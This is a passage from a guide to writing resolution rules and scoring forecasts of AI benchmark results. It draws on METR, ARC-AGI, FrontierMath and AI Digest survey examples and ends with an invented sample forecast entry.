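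A 20 percent cut in a horizon is about a third of a doubling, so if horizons double every four months, it moves a forecast date by only five or six weeks. But it can reverse the answer to a yes-or-no question, since an 18-hour horizon becomes 14.4 hours and no longer passes a 16-hour threshold.

A model sometimes has several results. In June 2026 METR published three figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and cautioned that they were not robust. A question about "METR's figure" for the model would have three possible answers.

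In September the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 62.7 percent on this benchmark with the Foundation's standard *harness*, the software that connects a model to the test, and 99.9 percent with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. The Foundation treats the first score as the fair comparison between companies. A forecast of "above 80 percent" would be right or wrong depending on the harness.

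### What a resolution rule must fix

A *resolution rule* is the written test used to decide what happened. LEAP's unusually thorough rule for FrontierMath uses Epoch AI's published results on the problems as they stood in April 2025. If the problems change, the Institute will pay somebody to test current models on the April 2025 versions. If that is impossible, it will consult at least three outside experts. It may also disqualify a score, or adjust it by an unspecified amount, if there is evidence that a model was trained on the problems.

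In June 2026, Epoch AI published a corrected version of the benchmark that addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems. This rule still requires scoring models on the old version, so the highest achievable score may be well below 100 percent, although not every error makes a model's answer count as wrong.

A rule for a benchmark question should settle at least these points:

| Point to settle | What can go wrong |
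|---|---|
| Version of the benchmark | An update to OSWorld, a test of computer use, changed most of its tasks in July 2025 |
| Tasks that count | The final 2025 score on RE-Bench covered only five of its seven problems |
| Who runs the test | OpenAI's o3 scored about 25 percent on FrontierMath in OpenAI's own tests and at most 18.7 in Epoch AI's |
| Harness and required reliability | A time horizon at 80 percent reliability is about a fifth of one at 50 percent |
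| "Above" or "at least" | METR reported "at least 16 hours" |
| Which date counts | METR may measure a model long after its release, or never |
| Later corrections | Epoch AI raised its reported OSWorld result from 66.3 to 72.6 percent after publication |
| Disappearance of the measure | OpenAI dropped persuasion from its risk ratings in 2025, so one survey question had no answer |

(The warning about late or missing measurements comes from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.)

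Many publishers void a question when the measure disappears. If it disappears because AI has outgrown it, voiding the question favours cautious forecasters by excluding their largest misses. It is better to settle every threshold that the remaining evidence can settle and void only the rest. Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026* also allows METR to replace its set of tasks, provided that the new set is a clear successor and tasks of the same length are about as difficult.

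### AI Digest's yearly surveys

The website AI Digest ran the survey that included RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified. It recruited 421 people, mainly through its newsletter and posts on X, to forecast where AI would be at the end of 2025. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so the panel leaned strongly towards fast progress. They could also give a range with an 80 percent chance of containing the result. Epoch AI's review has the outcomes:

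| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result | Share of 80 percent ranges containing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |

These forecasts were fairly good, but the FrontierMath median benefited from two errors that roughly cancelled out. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, and AI Digest updated the reference scores several weeks after launch. The median of the forecasts made before the o3 announcement was about 30 percent below the eventual result, and the median of those made afterwards was about 10 percent above it.

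The ranges for the benchmarks look well calibrated on average, but only about four in ten respondents gave a valid one. Respondents were also all forecasting the same few results, so a single surprise can make most of their ranges miss at once. The 130 ranges for Cybench are therefore far from 130 independent tests of calibration.

The panel did worse on revenue. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. Only 57.7 percent of the forecasters' ranges contained the result. The form had given a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the figure for the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion, so the low starting figure explains only part of the miss.

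AI Digest accepted forecasts for its 2026 survey until 25 January, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. The survey includes a question on how long METR's time horizons will take to double. On the matching Manifold market, traders' probabilities imply a median of just under four months and a 5 percent chance of more than seven. Forecasts from LEAP's experts imply a doubling time of about seven months for the 80 percent horizon in 2026, much longer than the traders expected.

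### Scoring people and the median

For a yes-or-no threshold, LEAP uses the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where yes counts as 1 and no as 0. Lower scores are better. Adding the scores for several thresholds gives one score for a level forecast. If the longest horizon at the end of 2026 were 20 hours, the METR poll would score (0.68 − 1)² + (0.29 − 0)² = 0.19. If it were 40 hours, the poll would score 0.61. A forecaster who gave 50 percent for both thresholds would score 0.50 in either case.

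When members give values instead of probabilities, LEAP uses what statisticians call pinball loss. If the result is above a forecast, the loss is the gap multiplied by that forecast's probability level. If it is below, the loss is the gap multiplied by one minus the level. Here are two invented forecasts for a result of 6 hours:

| | 25 percent value | Middle value | 75 percent value | Total loss |
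|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 hours | 3.4 hours | 5 hours | 1.00 + 1.30 + 0.75 = 3.05 |
| B | 3 hours | 5 hours | 9 hours | 0.75 + 0.50 + 0.75 = 2.00 |

B does better because her values are closer overall, although her top value is three hours too high. A publisher should take logarithms of horizons before scoring, because otherwise a few questions with very long horizons will dominate the total.

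Both scores reward people for giving their real beliefs, but a large prize for first place can undo this by encouraging extreme forecasts, as it might among business economists. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that LEAP's design does not remove this risk.

AI Digest publishes a leaderboard of forecasters, on which Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, came third for 2025 and the forecaster Peter Wildeford came 14th. The AI Futures Project reviewed the questions its staff had forecast worst, and found that two staff members had done worst on RE-Bench, where they predicted too much progress. One year's ranking is weak evidence of skill, because unusually fast or slow progress that year affects most of the questions together.

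The publisher should include the panel's median on the same leaderboard as the individual forecasters. The median usually beats most of them when their forecasts fall on both sides of the result, but it ranks in the middle when they are all too high or all too low. Its rank therefore helps to show whether the panel made a shared mistake.

### Marking stale forecasts

Cotra forecast in January 2026 that the longest 50 percent horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year. A month later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she wrote that her software forecasts already felt much too conservative.

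When a forecaster changes her mind like this, the publisher should keep the original number, since changing it would spoil the scoring, and add a dated note beside it. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) does something similar. It dates forecasts from different sources separately and lets readers see which questions changed after the forecasts were made.

Two labels would cover most cases. "Overtaken" would mean that a result has already passed the forecast level, as with the public's median of 3 hours. "Made before the current record" would mean that the forecast could still be right, but the forecaster may not have known the latest score. A publisher can apply both labels by comparing dates and scores, without judging whether the forecaster would now change the forecast.

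### A sample entry

This entry uses an invented panel and an invented benchmark called Ledger:

> Our panel gives a 46 percent chance that an AI model will score at least 90 percent on Ledger by 31 December 2028.

| Score of at least | Average chance | Middle half of the forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 93% | 90% to 99% |
| 80% | 74% | 60% to 90% |
| 90% | 46% | 25% to 65% |
| 95% | 21% | 5% to 30% |

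> Ledger is a set of 400 accounting tasks. The best score was 64 percent when we asked. Eight tasks have faulty answers, so the practical ceiling is 98 percent. Of our 40 members, 38 answered between 1 and 12 March 2027, and each gave a probability for all four levels. Members with high forecasts expect AI companies to train their models for this kind of work. Those with low forecasts think the tasks with missing paperwork will remain hard. We will use the highest score that Ledger's owners publish by 31 January 2029 for a model released by 31 December 2028. The model must attempt all 400 tasks in version 2.1 once each, with the owners' standard harness. Companies' own scores do not count. We will count corrections made by 31 January 2029 but not later ones. If the owners replace version 2.1, we will pay them to run the leading models on it. If the owners cannot do this, the two auditors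 named in the appendix will decide which levels models had passed, and we will void only the levels they cannot settle. We will then publish each member's Brier score by code number, with the score of the average forecast beside them. Note added on 2 June 2027: a model has scored 81 percent, so the 70 and 80 percent levels are settled. Members made all the forecasts above before this result.
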